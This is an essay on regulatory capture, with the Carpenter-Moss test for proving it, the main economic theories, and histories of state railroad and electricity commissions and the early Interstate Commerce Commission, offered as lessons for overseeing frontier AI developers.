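# Regulatory capture in railroads, telephones and utilities, and its lessons for overseeing frontier AI

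## What is regulatory capture, and what would prove it?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry repeatedly shifts regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The idea comes from economics and political science. Most of its classic cases are American: railroads, telephones, airlines, trucking and power companies, where government commissions once set prices and decided who could do business.

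Several of these industries are networks, which tend to end up with few owners. A railroad must buy land and lay track before it carries any freight, but after that each extra ton costs very little to carry. A rival serving the same two towns must pay for a second line, and the two companies then split traffic that one line could have carried. The company with more customers can spread its fixed costs over more of them and charge less, so the other tends to merge, fail or never start. Power lines and local telephone wires work the same way. Economists call this a natural monopoly: one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. Customers then have no other seller to switch to, which is the usual argument for economic regulation, in which a public body controls a firm's prices and service and often decides whether other firms may enter the market.

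Safety regulation exists because a brake failure or a gas leak can hurt people who had no say in how much the company spent on prevention. The government therefore writes rules, sends inspectors and imposes penalties. A company tends to want protection from rivals from an economic regulator, and fewer and cheaper demands from a safety regulator. But safety rules can also protect a company from rivals. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules which do good on balance can still favor large companies. Large drug companies bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank rules of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, drove many smaller banks out of business.

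### A definition with three conditions

The most demanding definition in the literature comes from Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy at Harvard Business School. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call regulation captured when, in law or in application, it consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Their test for a claim of capture has three parts:

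1. a stated model of the public interest, which others could show to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. intent and action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Neomi Rao, a law professor on a panel covered by The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured*, doubted that anyone could describe an uncaptured regime, because the public interest is so hard to define. In a piece for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a practical benchmark, the statute itself, since Congress passed it and the president signed it. The test is then whether the agency departed from the statute at the industry's urging. This works well enough when an agency neglects its duties, but badly if the industry wrote the statute.

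The third condition requires evidence of what companies wanted and did, usually from letters, testimony or lobbying records. Carpenter and Moss concede that even their best candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board, may not meet it, because proof of the industry's intent and action is elusive. The board, now abolished, controlled entry to American airline routes.

The bar for proving capture is high mainly because any rule moves money around, so somebody always gains from it. The economist Roger Noll warned that a search for the winners is virtually certain to succeed. George Stigler, the Chicago economist whose 1971 article made capture famous, had instead argued that analysts should deduce a policy's true purpose from its actual effects.

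In a 2021 ProMarket essay, Carpenter explains why that inference fails, using a mathematical model he published in 2004. In the model, an agency approves new products and learns from experience. It has decades of records on a large, old firm and almost none on a newcomer. When the two submit applications that look equally good, the agency is less uncertain about the old firm's product, so it approves that one sooner and waits for more data on the other. Over the years, this gives established firms a lasting advantage that looks just like favoritism, even though nobody lobbied and the agency only weighed risk. Carpenter reports that the model fits the behavior of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a safety regulator, far better than Stigler's does.

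In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which shielded existing stations from competition. Later scholars treated the decision as textbook capture, but Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Philip Wallach's largely critical review of the Carpenter and Moss book, summarizes their findings: engineers, radio manufacturers and amateurs all opposed the wider band, while broadcasters were split, and some of them were its strongest supporters. Similar caution applies to the lawyer Richard Olney's much-quoted 1892 letter about the Interstate Commerce Commission. The letter predicted that the commission would come round to the railroads' view, but it is not evidence that the commission did so.

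Some would require less proof. Sidney Shapiro, another law professor on the panel that The Regulatory Review covered, argued that when an agency frequently adopts rules that favor the firms it regulates, this "raises at least an inference of capture". That seems to be enough reason to investigate, but not enough to conclude that the agency is captured. Carpenter and Moss admit that the strict test will miss some real cases, especially where influence leaves no written record. They accept this because they think false accusations are far more common at present.

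### How much capture is too much?

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement, and weak if industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without wiping it out. Moss and Carpenter, in their *Conclusion* to the same book, put this into a small piece of algebra. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes, whether through lower benefits or higher costs. Let η (eta) be a cutoff, zero or higher, that decides between the regulation and something else. Then:

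- the regulation is worth having, before any capture, if B − K ≥ η;
- capture is strong if B − K − C < η, and weak if the regulation still reaches the cutoff.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule on railroad brakes prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $60 million, and that the cutoff for its net benefit is $10 million. Without capture, the rule nets $40 million, well above the cutoff. If the railroads get inspections reduced and $20 million of the harm returns, the rule still nets $20 million, so capture is weak and repeal would be a mistake. If $35 million of the harm returned, the net would fall to $5 million and capture would be strong. The tipping point is a loss of B − K − η, or $30 million.

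At $5 million, the rule still does some good. Calling that strong capture makes sense only if η stands for what the public could get from the alternative, such as a new agency with a better rule.

The tipping point also depends on the rule as much as on the lobbying. If the brake rule prevented only $72 million of harm, with the same costs and cutoff, a favor worth just over $2 million would be enough to make capture strong. A very valuable rule, on the other hand, could survive a great deal of industry influence and still be worth keeping. So strong capture is not the same thing as pervasive capture, though Moss and Carpenter expect the two to go together in practice. (Carpenter's undated ProMarket piece uses "strong" differently, for cases in which industry in effect writes the policy. That is a measure of control rather than harm.)

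C is hard to measure because it depends on what the same regulation would have achieved without the industry's influence, which nobody can observe. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare, but they base this on case studies and the existing literature, not on estimates of B, K and C for particular agencies.

### Six accounts of how it happens

The definition leaves open how an industry gets its way. The main theories explain this differently, so testing them requires different evidence.

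Marver Bernstein, a political scientist writing in 1955, thought regulatory commissions had a life cycle of gestation, vigorous youth, a maturity in which they lost their vitality, and old age and decline. If he was right, an agency should be toughest in its early years and then soften under the same statute. A commission that grew stricter in middle age would count against the theory. Richard Posner, in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014), objects to the metaphor because bodies decline by themselves, while a captured agency has, in his view, lost a war with the firms it regulates. He thinks Bernstein was describing such defeats.

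Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit from the start. Each consumer loses too little from a bad rule to bother learning about it, while each firm has a lot at stake and can organize. Political parties need votes and resources, and the industry supplies both. In return it may get a subsidy, but a subsidy attracts new firms who want a share, so an industry usually prefers control over entry. It may also seek price-fixing, or rules that hold back substitutes for its product. If this view is right, companies should ask for regulation, and regulators should then keep new competitors out. Stigler's most striking example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which was created in 1938 and had not allowed any new trunk airlines by 1971.

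Stigler also tried a statistical test. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads but posed little threat on long hauls. Stigler expected looser limits where the average rail haul was long, where farmers owned many trucks, and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors had the expected effect and together explained about half the variation among states. For six-wheel trucks, they explained about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. A second test, on when states began to license barbers, lawyers and nine other occupations, gave weaker results, which Stigler himself called "not robust".

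This evidence concerns economic regulation, and it is suggestive rather than strong, because a legislature that cared only about its highways would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads. The best evidence is that Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. It is hard to explain that difference by road wear.

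Many industries fought their own regulation, which Stigler's account does not easily explain. Carpenter notes that the drug companies best placed to gain from the safety laws of 1938 and 1962 opposed both fiercely. Peltzman (ProMarket, 2021) accepts the point and distinguishes how a regulation begins from how it operates. Industries often, perhaps mostly, resist a new agency, but once it exists they usually play a prominent part in what it does. A company's opposition to a law is therefore weak evidence about how much influence the company will have ten years later.

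Peltzman had already loosened the theory in another way in a 1976 paper, which treated the regulator as a politician who balances several groups. Suppose the regulator loses political support as the price rises, because customers resent it, and gains support as the industry's profit rises. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak, so a small price cut costs the firms almost nothing and pleases every customer. A regulator who wants support will therefore set the price below the monopoly level, but above the competitive level if the industry's backing is worth enough. We should then see compromises that spread the gains over several groups, including some outside the regulated firms. Peltzman recalls that by 1970 the main beneficiaries of federal freight regulation were truckers and their unionized workers, while railroads were going bankrupt.

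In 1991 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled how a firm could capture the agency that oversees it. In their model, the firm knows its own costs but the legislature does not, so the legislature relies on the agency, which sometimes finds out. If the agency learns that costs are low, an honest report would cut the firm's profits, so the firm will pay up to the amount it stands to lose to keep the agency silent. It could offer a bribe or, more discreetly, a later job. Evidence of this kind of capture would show that the agency withheld information and received a favor in return.

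The political scientist Nolan McCarty models how capture can happen without secrets or favors. In his model, the industry is so complex that the agency cannot work out the effects of its own rules without the firms' help, so even an entirely public-spirited regulator ends up making policy that suits them. If he is right, pro-industry decisions should become more common as the subject gets more technical, and rarer where the agency has its own expertise. The public may still do better under such a regulator than under a ban or no regulation at all. Wallach doubts two of the model's key assumptions: that enough spending will always buy accurate knowledge of what a rule does, and that firms fully understand the harm they cause. The second seems especially doubtful for a new technology.

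These two models can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since the agency goes easy on the firm in both, but they call for opposite remedies. Dividing oversight between two agencies makes collusion harder, because neither holds all the information. But if the problem is a shortage of expertise, Moss and Carpenter observe, dividing oversight could spread that expertise thinner and leave both agencies more dependent on the industry.

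The last account is cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the industry's worldview and sincerely act on it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak names three routes. People give more weight to the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Kwak cites laboratory experiments in support. In one, experimenters labeled some players "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and those players received better offers in a bargaining game. He also tells of a company executive who introduced himself to a visitor, thinking the visitor was from the new consumer protection agency. The visitor replied, "No, I'm one of you," and turned out to work for the bank regulator.

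If Kwak is right about cultural capture, regulators who share an industry's schools, careers and friends should lean toward it even with no prospect of a reward. But people hold beliefs for many reasons at once, and he grants that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. Kwak (2013) writes in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post about the chapter, that the hard part was distinguishing the idea from "plain old ideology". Wallach objects more strongly that the concept lets a critic dismiss anyone who agrees with an industry as its unwitting victim, without answering their argument. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to cultural capture as to other capture, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately set out to produce it. That rule is sensible, but few allegations of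 cultural capture are likely to satisfy it.

### Keeping rivals out and wearing rules down

Stigler and Bernstein worried about what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which an established firm uses regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which a firm gets the rules that bind it weakened, delayed or left unenforced. One of their plausible examples comes from the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised.

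The difference matters most when choosing a remedy. If a rule exists to block competitors, repealing it removes the barrier. But if an industry has weakened a safety rule, repeal gives the industry the rest of what it wanted, and the better answer is to restore the rule or replace the agency. Some rules are open to both suspicions. Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for the FDA to regulate tobacco, and Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company hoped to hinder upstart competitors. Anyone considering repealing a health rule for that reason would have to ask how much protection would be lost.

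Posner thinks the term has become too broad to be useful. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), he called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one, despite weak evidence, but forty years later he suggested retiring the term. The old commissions each governed a single industry, so firms had good reason to take control of them and use them against competitors. Since the 1970s, much regulation has come from bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which cover many industries at once. Companies mostly want that regulation to cost them less, so they try to weaken the agency rather than take it over. Posner also excludes from capture any law that the legislature designed to protect an industry. This would rule out a good deal of Stigler's evidence, since state legislatures passed the truck limits and the licensing laws.

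Moss and Carpenter agree with him about the change in regulation but keep the word, with a broader definition. Wallach suspects a political motive. He argues that the old idea of capture helped bring about deregulation, and that proponents of the new one use its prestige to argue for more regulation. Carpenter has since wavered, writing in 2021 that people apply "capture" too lazily, often to any outcome they dislike. The broader definition is still more useful for safety regulation, where a company has more to gain from a weak inspector than from a closed market. But it is safe to use only if each claim specifies the kind of capture alleged and meets the same three conditions.

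People now ask the question about artificial intelligence because the situation looks familiar. The few companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, know much more about their systems than any government does. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models but often cannot block a release. Some people want a licensing regime, under which developers would need official permission to train or release certain models. One fear is that licenses would shut out smaller rivals. Another is that the companies would gradually weaken whatever rules bind them. Much of the best-known evidence on capture concerns prices and market entry, so it bears more directly on the first fear than on the second.

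## Who wanted state commissions, the public or the companies?

American states set up regulatory commissions in two waves, for railroads around 1870 and for electricity companies after 1907. Farmers and merchants demanded the railroad commissions, which the railroads mostly fought. Leaders of the electricity industry, however, campaigned for commissions to regulate it. If Stigler was right that an industry acquires regulation for its own benefit, the electricity commissions should have treated their industry more favorably than the railroad commissions treated theirs. Both kinds of commission were mainly economic regulators, so we can learn little from them about regulating safety.

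### Publicity in Massachusetts, price limits in the Midwest

Massachusetts created a board of railroad commissioners in 1869. Its leading member, Charles Francis Adams Jr., believed that a regulator could achieve most of its aims by publishing facts and relying on public opinion. The board could demand information from the railroads, investigate complaints and accidents, and publish recommendations, but it could not set rates. A railroad that ignored it risked bad publicity and, if the legislature took the board's side, a stricter law.

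Midwestern farmers wanted limits on railroad rates, not just publicity. Railroads between the big cities competed with each other and, when the water wasn't frozen, with boats on the Great Lakes and the Mississippi. Most farm towns had one railroad and no river, and farmers there complained that they paid too much for the short trip to the nearest hub. A farmers' organization called the Grange took up the complaint. In 1873 and 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which typically set maximum rates for passengers and freight and limited how much a railroad's prices could differ between customers.

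The railroads challenged the state laws in court. *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* (Kanazawa and Noll, 1994) explains that they could cite an 1819 Supreme Court ruling that a corporate charter was a contract, which a state could not rewrite by passing a new law. They also argued that rate limits took their property without due process. They lost in 1877, when the Court held in *Munn v. Illinois*, a case about grain warehouses, that a state could regulate property "clothed with a public interest". In companion cases it upheld the railroad laws too, except where a railroad's charter specifically exempted it. In 1886 the Court reversed itself on interstate shipments and barred states from regulating any part of them. That ruling added to the pressure for the federal Interstate Commerce Commission, which was created the next year.

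Adams detested the Granger laws. *The Effects of the Granger Acts* (Charles Detrick, 1903) quotes an 1875 essay in which Adams called Wisconsin's version the "most ignorant, arbitrary, and wholly unjustifiable" law in railroad history and invoked the commandment against stealing. He was still a commissioner then, and he became president of the Union Pacific Railroad in 1884. This might suggest cultural capture, but the same essay credits the farmers' movement with a great deal of good work. Others could also check the essay's main practical complaint, that investors would stop building railroads in these states.

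### How Illinois voted

Illinois wrote railroad regulation into its constitution in 1870. The governor had vetoed a strong bill the year before because he doubted that it was constitutional, so the new constitution required the legislature to set reasonable maximum rates. The delegates worried that one unpopular article might lead voters to reject the whole document, so they put the most controversial articles, including the one on railroads, to separate votes. The returns show how much support the railroad article had in each county.

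Kanazawa and Noll used those returns to work out what voters expected regulation to do. If it was going to help the railroads run a cartel, shippers everywhere had reason to vote no. If it was going to bring prices down to a fair level, towns with a single railroad had the most to gain, and towns with plenty of competition had almost nothing. If the state was going to force rates so low that the railroads lost their investment, towns that already had a line would get cheap service for years, but towns still waiting for one might never get it.

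The study covers 101 counties, excluding Cook County, which contains Chicago. Kanazawa and Noll related each county's share of votes in favor to the number of farms per person, grain output per farm, coal production, railroad coverage, the number of competing companies, access to river ports and party loyalty. The railroad article won at least two-thirds of the vote in every county, which is very hard to reconcile with the cartel theory. With the other factors at their averages, predicted support rose from 78 percent in a county with no railroad to 90 percent in the county with the best coverage, and from 77 percent where farms grew the least grain to 92 percent where they grew the most and so had the most to ship.

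Counties with several competing railroads supported regulation more strongly than counties with only one, which is hard to reconcile with the fair-price explanation. Perhaps farmers there voted to help farmers elsewhere, or hoped the state would push rates below cost. County totals can't settle this because they don't show how individuals voted or why.

The delegates were less enthusiastic than the voters. About three-quarters of them voted to keep the rate limits, and less than two-thirds took the voters' side on another railroad question, so many delegates opposed what a large majority of their constituents wanted. Support was higher among delegates from areas with better railroad coverage. For a delegate from an area with no line, the predicted chance of supporting rate limits was 21 percent for a Republican and 9 percent for a Democrat. Where coverage was best, it was above 95 percent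 for both. Kanazawa and Noll infer from the gap between delegates and voters that a small, well-organized industry has more influence over representatives than over the public. That seems plausible, but they do not present letters or payments as evidence of this influence, and a delegate from a county without a railroad could sincerely have feared that it would never get one.

Detrick traced how the fear spread so widely. In 1885 Arthur Hadley, later president of Yale, wrote that no Wisconsin railroad paid a dividend in the second year of the state's rate law and that construction had stopped. A similar claim had appeared in 1876 in an article that the presidents of two Wisconsin railroads had requested. In 1891 a vice-president of the Louisville & Nashville Railroad read Hadley's account to a committee of the Tennessee senate, pointing out that Hadley had no stake in railroads.

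Detrick's own figures, which Kanazawa and Noll reproduce, mostly contradict the story. In 1874 and 1875, when all four Granger states had their laws, their railroad track grew by 6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent in four similar neighboring states without such laws and 5.5 percent nationally. Illinois added 11.8 percent between 1873 and 1875, against 8.6 percent in Indiana. Minnesota is the exception, where growth fell from 79 percent between 1871 and 1873 to 2.1 percent in the year its law was in force.

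Two years is a short time to judge an industry that plans its lines years ahead, and the financial crash of 1873 also affected the figures. Illinois had a building boom in 1871, before it had a working rate law. The state's commission attributed the boom to towns that were anxious to get lines built before the subsidies they had voted expired, and to older railroads that were rushing to occupy territory before rivals did. The figures show that the predicted standstill did not happen outside Minnesota, but they don't prove that rate limits were harmless in the long run.

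The railroads still won much of the political fight. In 1875 Minnesota replaced a board that set maximum rates with a single commissioner who could only examine the books and report to the governor. Wisconsin repealed its law in 1876, and by the end of the decade only Illinois still had strong regulation. The Grange was shrinking, but that alone does not explain which states kept their laws. Between its peak and July 1876, the number of local Granges relative to the farm population fell by roughly half in Iowa and Minnesota, and by even more in Illinois. A likely reason the Illinois law survived is that the state constitution required the legislature to regulate rates, so a legislature friendly to the railroads could not simply abandon regulation.

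Support for regulation outlived the Grange and extended beyond people who disliked railroads. William Larrabee, a former governor of Iowa, had promoted, owned and briefly run railroads, and as a state senator had sponsored a law letting towns tax themselves to help build them. He had expected competition to correct any abuses, but in *The Railroad Question* he describes changing his mind. By 1893 he wanted government to control the railroads as thoroughly as it controlled the post office.

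### California's elected commission

California gave its commission far more power than Massachusetts did, at least on paper. The state's 1879 constitution created a board of three elected commissioners who could set railroad rates. Under its terms, quoted in a federal court opinion on OpenJurist, a railroad that charged more than the board allowed could be fined up to $20,000 for each offense, and an employee who collected the excess could go to jail for a year. Courts had to treat the board's rates as "conclusively just and reasonable", so a company could not defend itself by arguing that they were too low.

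For the next thirty years, critics charged that the Southern Pacific, the state's dominant railroad, controlled the board. Historians of the state generally hold that two of the first three commissioners profited from dealings with the railroad or its friends. The other evidence concerns the company's politics more broadly. FoundSF's *Politics of Business* says the railroad put large amounts of time and money into politics throughout the late nineteenth century. *Address to Voters*, a campaign document of the period, attacked the company's "domination of the State" and blamed a Republican party boss for keeping the issue out of the platform. Though partisan, it concedes that ordinary Republican voters also opposed the railroad.

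Other evidence suggests that the Southern Pacific did not fully control its regulator. George Stoneman, the third of the original commissioners, opposed the railroad and won the governorship in 1882. In 1895 a later board ordered a cut in grain rates, and the railroad had to go to federal court to fight it. The railroad did not always get its way elsewhere either. FoundSF recounts that San Francisco business leaders forced it to accept much less waterfront land than it wanted and kept it from taking over an island in the bay.

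A case from 1910 shows how hard it is to judge such a board by outcomes. Los Angeles merchants objected to the $2.50 that railroads charged to deliver each freight car to an industrial siding. According to SNAC's *Board of Railroad Commissioners of the State of California* (2016), the dispute went to the state board and then to the Interstate Commerce Commission, where the merchants won. The state board may have failed them, or they may have needed a federal ruling however sympathetic the board was, because states by then had no authority over interstate shipments.

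Hiram Johnson won the governorship that year by promising to drive the Southern Pacific out of politics. In 1911 California strengthened the commission's powers, enlarged it to five members and had the governor appoint them instead of holding elections. The commission soon began to regulate other utilities as well. Ending the elections could weaken the railroad's influence because few voters follow a contest for railroad commissioner closely, and a company that can sway party nominations can strongly influence who wins. Appointment made one well-known politician answerable for the whole board, but it also made the board's independence depend on who was governor.

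### Samuel Insull asks for regulation

In June 1898 Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison and president of the electricity industry's main trade association, asked his colleagues to support public control of their own prices. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints his argument. Insull said that competition frightened investors, so companies had to pay more interest, which was their largest cost. He added that competitors always ended up merging, and customers then paid for two sets of equipment. He proposed that "exclusive franchises should be coupled with the conditions of public control". Each company would get a territory to itself, and in exchange a public body would set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit.

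This argument is respectable and close to the textbook case for regulating a natural monopoly. It was also a defense against cities that wanted to run their own power plants, an idea Insull attacked at length in the same speech. Most other executives in the industry disagreed with him at first.

A change in the law had made the trade more attractive. In March 1898, three months before the speech, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Smyth v. Ames* that regulated prices must allow a company a fair return on its investment. The railroads of the 1870s had no such guarantee, so they had reason to warn that a state commission might ruin them. An electricity company in 1898 had much less to fear.

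The campaign took nearly a decade to succeed. The working paper *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure* (McGuire and Granovetter, 1999) reconstructs it from private letters and trade records. In 1905 the National Civic Federation, a group of business, labor and public figures, began a large study comparing public with private ownership of utilities. Private utilities, their executives and their suppliers paid almost all of its $150,000 cost. The Federation's secretary privately told a fundraiser to present the donations as help in the fight against city ownership. A gas company executive hired the experts. City-owned plants opened their accounts to the investigators, but the private companies refused to.

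Even so, the investigators could not agree on whether public or private ownership worked better, and the first press reports called the study's results inconclusive. But 19 of the 21 committee members agreed that a utility should be a regulated monopoly, whoever owned it. The Federation then promoted the study as a case for state regulation. John Commons, the economist who had served as its secretary, drafted a bill for Wisconsin that included nearly all of the recommendations.

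Wisconsin and New York passed laws regulating utilities in 1907. According to the Cato Institute's *Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, the Wisconsin law, which other states copied, let the state's commission set rates, control new power capacity and approve the sale of utility stocks and bonds. It also required new companies to get a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" before entering the market. Another 22 states adopted state regulation between 1911 and 1915.

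The early rulings gave the private companies much of what they had wanted. New York's commission prohibited direct competition and stopped a city-owned system from expanding beyond the city limits. Wisconsin's commission refused to allow new city-owned plants where a private company already operated. McGuire and Granovetter also report that the Wisconsin commission approved rate increases for 50 of the 52 private companies that applied and turned down 28 of the 39 city-owned plants that asked to cut their rates. Approval rates can mislead, however, if companies only apply when they expect to win.

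Reformers also wanted state commissions, partly because city franchises were notoriously corrupt. New York's governor, Charles Evans Hughes, who had made his name in 1905 by investigating what New York City's gas and electricity companies charged, toured the state to promote the bill. McGuire and Granovetter show convincingly that the industry shaped the proposal, but they can't show that New York would have had no commission, or a tougher one, without the industry's money.

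### What happened to prices and investment

In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland published the first statistical test of whether state commissions lowered electricity prices. Sam Peltzman describes their method in *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (Chicago Booth Review, 1993). About a third of the states still had no state regulation in the early 1920s, so Stigler and Friedland could compare states with and without commissions. They related each state's electricity prices to its income, urban population, fuel costs and share of cheap hydroelectric power, then checked whether having a commission made any further difference. The difference was less than 5 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. They concluded that customers and capital could move too easily for a regulator to have much effect. They wrote that the commissions' countless rulings were proof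 "not of effective regulation, but of the desire to regulate", a line reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023).

The 5 percent figure was a mistake. A regression coefficient measures the effect of a one-unit change, and the original analysis had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which made the coefficient ten times too small. It also used common logarithms, which are 2.3 times smaller than the natural logarithms that give percentage effects directly. Peltzman reran the analysis on Friedland's original data and estimated that regulation had lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half, though these effects could still have been due to chance. One of the most influential findings in the field, that regulation did nothing, therefore came from data too imprecise to show whether it had an effect.

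Gregg Jarrell had already raised a different objection in 1978. In states without commissions, cities regulated the companies through franchises, so the comparison was between two kinds of regulation. According to *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012), Jarrell found that the states that adopted commissions before 1917 already had lower prices than the others, and that their prices fell more slowly afterward. He concluded that companies had sought state commissions to escape cities that were holding prices down.

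Jarrell's finding and the corrected Stigler and Friedland estimate can both be true. Regulated states could have had cheaper electricity in the 1920s because it was cheaper there before regulation began, even if the commissions then slowed the fall in prices. But prices in those states might have fallen more slowly even without commissions, since states that start with unusually low prices often have less room to cut them. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, modeled regulation as itself responding to prices. Their results suggested that agencies respond more to the companies, stepping in when prices and profits fall.

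Later economists viewed the early commissions more favorably. A power station is expensive and cannot be moved, so once a company has built one, city officials can demand bribes or force rates down, and the company has little choice but to accept. A company that expects this will build less. In 2006 Christopher Knittel found that states adopted commissions earlier when they had capacity shortages, few homes with electricity and low prices. In 2008 John Neufeld found that states with more capacity per person adopted them earlier. Knittel's result suggests a wish for new power stations and Neufeld's a wish to protect existing ones, but both fit the idea that state commissions protected investors from city politics. On that view, higher prices might have been necessary to get enough electricity.

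Lyon and Wilson used investment to test the two explanations. Companies should have built more if commissions protected honest investors, and less if commissions let monopolies raise prices, because customers would then have used less electricity. Using census data from every fifth year between 1902 and 1937, they found that companies built less under state commissions. In states without a commission, private generating capacity grew by an average of about 120 percent every five years. In an estimate that compared each state with itself over time, state regulation cut that growth by almost half. The effect was greatest in fast-growing states. They calculated that without state regulation, California would have had 195 percent more capacity in 1937, and New Hampshire only 2 percent more.

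This is the best evidence for capture in the electricity studies, but it is less solid than it sounds. The estimate of almost half only just passes a loose test of statistical significance, and the effect almost disappears in a simpler version of the model. Slower construction is also not always bad for customers, since a commission may save everyone money by stopping two companies from building rival stations in the same city. Lyon and Wilson's partial answer is that output also grew more slowly, as one would expect if prices were too high. But they acknowledge that this is somewhat at odds with earlier work by William Hausman and Neufeld.

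### Was either wave captured?

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture starts by stating a model of the public interest. For the railroads, a reasonable model is that rates should be low enough to protect towns with one line and high enough to encourage new lines. Creating the Illinois commission did not shift policy away from that model. The public voted overwhelmingly for the commission, and the railroads opposed it.

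The repeals in Wisconsin and Minnesota look more like corrosive capture, because the railroads led the campaign and relied on a prediction about investment that, in Wisconsin at least, seems to have been badly exaggerated. But it was mostly legislatures that gave way, and the drop in construction in Minnesota gave legislators there an honest reason to reconsider. In California, the railroad's political effort is well documented, but to show capture one would also have to go through the board's decisions and find that it repeatedly set or tolerated rates that an independent board would have cut.

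Electricity presents the opposite difficulty. Insull's speech, the letters and the donations provide plenty of proof of intent, but whether policy shifted toward the companies depends on how the public interest is defined. If it means cheap and plentiful power from whoever can supply it, the early rulings against city-owned plants look like such a shift, and a clear case of entry-barrier capture. If it means avoiding wasteful duplication, the same rulings could be sound policy. The studies of prices and investment favor the capture interpretation, but none is strong enough to settle the question. Nor do they show strong capture, because the alternative was a franchise system with serious corruption of its own.

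The commissions that companies asked for behaved differently from the ones they fought, most clearly over market entry. New York and Wisconsin began protecting private utilities from competition almost as soon as their laws took effect, while Illinois used its powers to limit what railroads could charge. This contrast is only suggestive, because the industries were different and the courts had changed the rules between the two periods. Company opposition at the start also did little to ensure effective regulation. Wisconsin's railroads escaped their rate law within two years, and California's spent three decades under a board that could, in theory, have fined them $20,000 for a single overcharge.

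## Did the railroads capture the Interstate Commerce Commission?

In the 1880s the Wabash railroad charged ten cents more per hundred pounds to carry freight to New York from Gilman, Illinois, than from Peoria, although the trip from Peoria was 86 miles longer. Illinois took the company to court under a state law against such pricing, according to a case summary from Oxford University Press. The case led to the 1886 ruling that barred states from regulating interstate shipments. Congress responded within months by passing the Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887. The act created the Interstate Commerce Commission, a five-member body that became the model for later federal regulators.

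Historians and economists have argued since the 1960s about whether the commission served the railroads. The answer depends heavily on the decade, because Congress and the courts changed the commission's powers several times. The argument is almost entirely about economic regulation. The commission also did safety work, but freight rates and share prices don't measure how well it did that.

### What the commission could and could not do

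The 1887 Act required "reasonable and just" rates but did not define the phrase. It banned secret discounts and favors, required railroads to publish their prices in lists called tariffs, and banned pools, in which competing railroads divided up their traffic or revenue. A pool is a very effective way to run a cartel because a railroad that has to share its revenue gains little by undercutting the others.

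The commission could hold hearings and order a railroad to stop breaking the law. It could not set rates, and it had to ask a federal court to enforce any order a railroad ignored. In *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*, a symposium edited by Kearney, Speta and colleagues, the legal historian James Ely calls the Act an untidy compromise. Congress never decided whether it wanted the railroads to compete or cooperate.

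Judges weakened the commission almost at once. They refused to accept its findings of fact and let railroads bring new evidence to court, so a company that lost before the commission could largely retry its case there. In 1897 the Supreme Court approved that practice in *ICC v. Alabama Midland*. The Court also held that competition from other carriers could excuse a railroad from the Act's ban on charging more for a short trip than for a longer one. In another case that year, it ruled that the commission could reject an unreasonable rate but could not set the new one. By 1903 the commission was reporting that its orders had "no binding effect".

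Congress did not reverse the 1897 rate ruling until the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the commission set maximum rates. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 restored the short-haul rule and let the commission suspend a proposed increase while it investigated. The Transportation Act of 1920 instead required the commission to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a fair return on the value of their property. It also allowed pools again if the commission approved them, and gave the commission power over minimum rates, so it could stop a railroad from charging too little.

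### Richard Olney's advice

On December 28, 1892, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney wrote to Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, advising him not to try to abolish the commission. Olney, who became attorney general of the United States ten weeks later, wrote that the commission could be "of great use to the railroads", because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people" and to grow more sympathetic to the railroads as it aged.

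People often quote Olney's letter as a confession, but many quotations leave out a clause near the beginning. The version on The Quotations Page includes it, and there Olney describes the commission "as its functions have now been limited by the courts". So he thought the supervision was nominal because judges had limited it. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had let a grain dealer refuse to answer a grand jury's questions about secret rates. The commissioners themselves were still willing to confront the railroads, and they spent the next few years fighting them in court and losing.

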